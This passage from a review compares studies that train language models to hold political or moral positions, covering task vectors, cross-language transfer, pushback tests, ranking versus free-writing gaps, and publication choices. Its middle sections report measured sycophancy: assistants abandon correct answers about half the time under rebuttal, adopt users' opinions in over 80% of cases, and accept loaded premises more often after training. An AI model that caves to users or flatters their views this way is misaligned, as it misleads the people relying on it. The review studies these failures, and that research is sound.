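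Agarwal and Choudhury found a clearer limit by working directly with their models' parameters. They calculated a task vector, the list of changes that training had made to the parameters, and tried to reverse a model's priority by subtracting it. This produced garbage, because subtraction also removed what the model had learned about following instructions. They therefore estimated the instruction-following part by averaging the task vectors of two models with opposite priorities, and removed that part from the original vector. They then built the reversed model as:

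new parameters = starting parameters + γ₁ × instruction part - γ₂ × remaining preference part

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ were tuned on separate dilemmas. The reversed 3B models reached at least 97% of the accuracy of directly trained models, except on one value pair in Hindi.

Adding two preference vectors did not produce the priority they jointly imply, such as honesty over autonomy from honesty over justice and justice over autonomy. The combined models answered almost at random, and the vectors for different conflicts were more than 80 degrees apart, so they had little in common. Adding vectors is a harder test than asking a trained model a new question, but the result suggests that training on separate pairs doesn't give a model a general ranking of values from which it can derive other priorities.

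The training carried over better across languages. Weeber and colleagues trained the models only in English but also tested them in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions moved by about the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages they describe after training was in the right-wing Llama model's views on the welfare state.

The trained models gave usable answers less often than the untrained ones. They clearly agreed or disagreed in 96.3% of responses in English, but only 86.5% in French and 87.0% in Spanish. The untrained models did so in about 98% or more of responses in all three languages. The paper's main text calls the effect minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than ten points in French, although the two averages cover different sets of models. The researchers suggest that the models may sometimes have replied in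 English.

Training on English pairs may therefore be enough to shift a model's stance in related languages, but a developer should still read its answers in each language. This transfer is a disadvantage if a party's French- and German-speaking branches disagree, because training the model on one branch's answers may also change the answers it gives for the other.

### When the user pushes back

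A model that states a position when first asked may abandon it when the user objects. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, and found that training can make a model "decisive but pliable".

The training used reinforcement learning instead of fixed preference pairs. Its 780 prompts combined each of 156 dilemmas with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and then judged every pair of arguments itself, in both orders. Training made the model more likely to produce the winning arguments. The table gives results on other researchers' benchmarks.

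| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more direct and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it accepted the user's premises more often. Scoring by a separate 31-billion-parameter judge also showed a 4.3-point increase in accepted premises. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and they trained each version only once.

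Suppose a user asks a party's model, "Since vouchers only help the rich, how should the state make schools fairer?" A model that is easily swayed by a prompt's wording might accept the premise and confidently recommend the close alternative, more money for every school. Swapping the order of answer options in a test wouldn't reveal this weakness.

The training also changed the model's tone more than its doctrine. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common across the frameworks, but Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. A developer could easily mistake the more confident tone for a better grasp of the position.

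Prompting with four carefully chosen example answers, without any training, had a similar side effect. It reduced verdict changes to 2.1% and siding with the storyteller to 26.8%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

Unlike these tests, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) included a user who argues back. It tested three general assistants at several stages of training. After an assistant answered a mathematical or medical question correctly, GPT-5.5 supplied four increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple objection to one with citations. In another test, users described their background and beliefs, then asked for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. The table gives the share of cases in which the model abandoned a correct answer or adopted the user's opinion.

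| Assistant | Abandons correct answer, after SFT | After preference training | Adopts user's opinion, after SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B (APO) | 53.4% | 48.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B (DPO) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.9% | 45.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |

Preference training made two of the assistants slightly more resistant to rebuttals and one slightly less. All three still gave way about half the time or more. None had been trained to hold a particular position, so these figures show only a developer's possible starting point. A model that adopts the user's opinion in over 80% of cases will represent a party's views poorly unless further training changes this.

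Single-question pairs give the model no practice in dealing with objections. A developer could add prompts that contain an earlier answer and a user's objection to it. The chosen response would answer the objection and keep the party's position, and the rejected one would switch to the close alternative. None of these studies tested such pairs. Maiya and colleagues report that their trained personas held up better against attempts to break them than personas created by prompting or activation steering. That supports training over prompting, but it doesn't show whether the DPO stage or the later SFT stage was responsible.

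### Why correct rankings can produce the wrong text

Forced-choice tests can make a model look better trained than it is. Weeber and colleagues also asked their models to write short opinionated statements on 12 contrasts, such as privatisation versus public ownership. The left-trained models wrote the most left-wing statements and the right-trained models the least. Right-wing training made the writing less left-wing, but almost all the models still leaned left.

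The researchers take this as confirming their forced-choice results. It does confirm the direction of the change, but such a model is unlikely to satisfy a right-wing party.

The training format probably contributed to this gap. The pairs trained the models to choose between agreement and disagreement after reading a statement, not to write right-wing arguments, so any effect on free writing had to carry over through shared parameters. Suppose training raises the share of right-wing choices from 20% to 80%, which increases the log odds by 2.77. If right-wing statements also start at 20% in free writing, and only 30% of the log-odds increase carries over, their share rises to just 36%, and the model still usually writes left-wing statements.

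Training on full paragraphs doesn't fully remove the problem, because the model may rarely begin an answer the way the paired responses do. Suppose a model opens with "Yes, the state should" 10% of the time and with a neutral phrase the other 90%. After the "Yes" opening, it recommends vouchers 90% of the time and money for every school 10% of the time. It therefore prefers the voucher answer to the close alternative by a log-probability margin of 2.2, but users see vouchers in only 9% of answers. DPO doesn't directly make the "Yes" opening more likely when both responses in a pair share it, because the gradients from the two copies cancel.

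In Chen and colleagues' models, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a split in the other direction. After training, their model changed its own moral verdicts less often when the options swapped places, but it became less consistent at comparing pairs of arguments written by people. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. On the pairs that the model could decide both before and after training, its accuracy barely changed (82.4% before and 82.2% after).

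### Misuse and disclosure

Researchers have made different decisions about what is safe to publish. Weeber and colleagues withheld their left- and right-wing models because someone could use them to run social media bots. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also withheld theirs, and warn that the method could produce persuasive arguments for a verdict fixed in advance. Agiza and colleagues published their code and data, and needed only one graphics card for training. Maiya and colleagues released all their trained models, including the one with the malicious persona.

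Wachter and colleagues worry about automated propaganda and about slanted models used for search or teaching. They cite research showing that people consider slanted output more objective when it matches their own politics. A party's supporters may therefore be the least likely to notice that a model favors their party, which is a good reason to label such a model clearly. They also reported in 2025 that OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning but its moderation tool didn't check for it, and that Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 didn't ban it. They propose independent tests that measure separately how often a model avoids political questions and which way it leans when it answers.

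### The studies compared

The table leaves out studies that used only SFT, such as the five-position experiment and Rozado's left- and right-wing models. Only three of the studies below compared a preference loss with SFT in a way that is relevant to choosing between them, and their results conflict. None reports deliberately selecting close alternatives as the rejected responses.

| Study | Method | Chosen and rejected responses | Training data | Closeness of the alternatives | Result against SFT |
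|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stammbach and colleagues | ORPO | Comments by the target party's candidates and by another party's | 92,986 comments | Mixed, some close by chance | ORPO ahead, neither method tuned |
| Berdoz and colleagues | ORPO | Construction not described | 48 questions per candidate | Yes against no | SFT ahead |
| Agiza and colleagues | DPO | Answers in line with one American party and with the other | 2,800 pairs (right), 2,300 (left) | Opposed positions, often in similar wording | Unclear, because the data differed too |
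| *Digital Pantheon* | SFT, then DPO | The manifesto's policy, and an opposed or non-committal answer | At least one pair per manifesto passage | Opposed or neutral | Not tested |
| Agarwal and Choudhury | SFT or DPO | The letters of the right and wrong options | 3,200 dilemmas per value conflict | Two competing actions in the same story | SFT slightly ahead |
| Maiya and colleagues | DPO with an SFT term, then SFT | A teacher's answer with the constitution, and the model's own without it | General and persona-specific prompts, then 12,000 self-written texts | The model's default | Compared with prompting and steering instead |
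| Weeber and colleagues | DPO | Agreement and disagreement with a statement | 20,000 examples per side | Opposed | Not tested |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | The model's own arguments, ranked by itself | 780 prompts | Arguments from the same ethical framework | Compared with example answers in the prompt instead |
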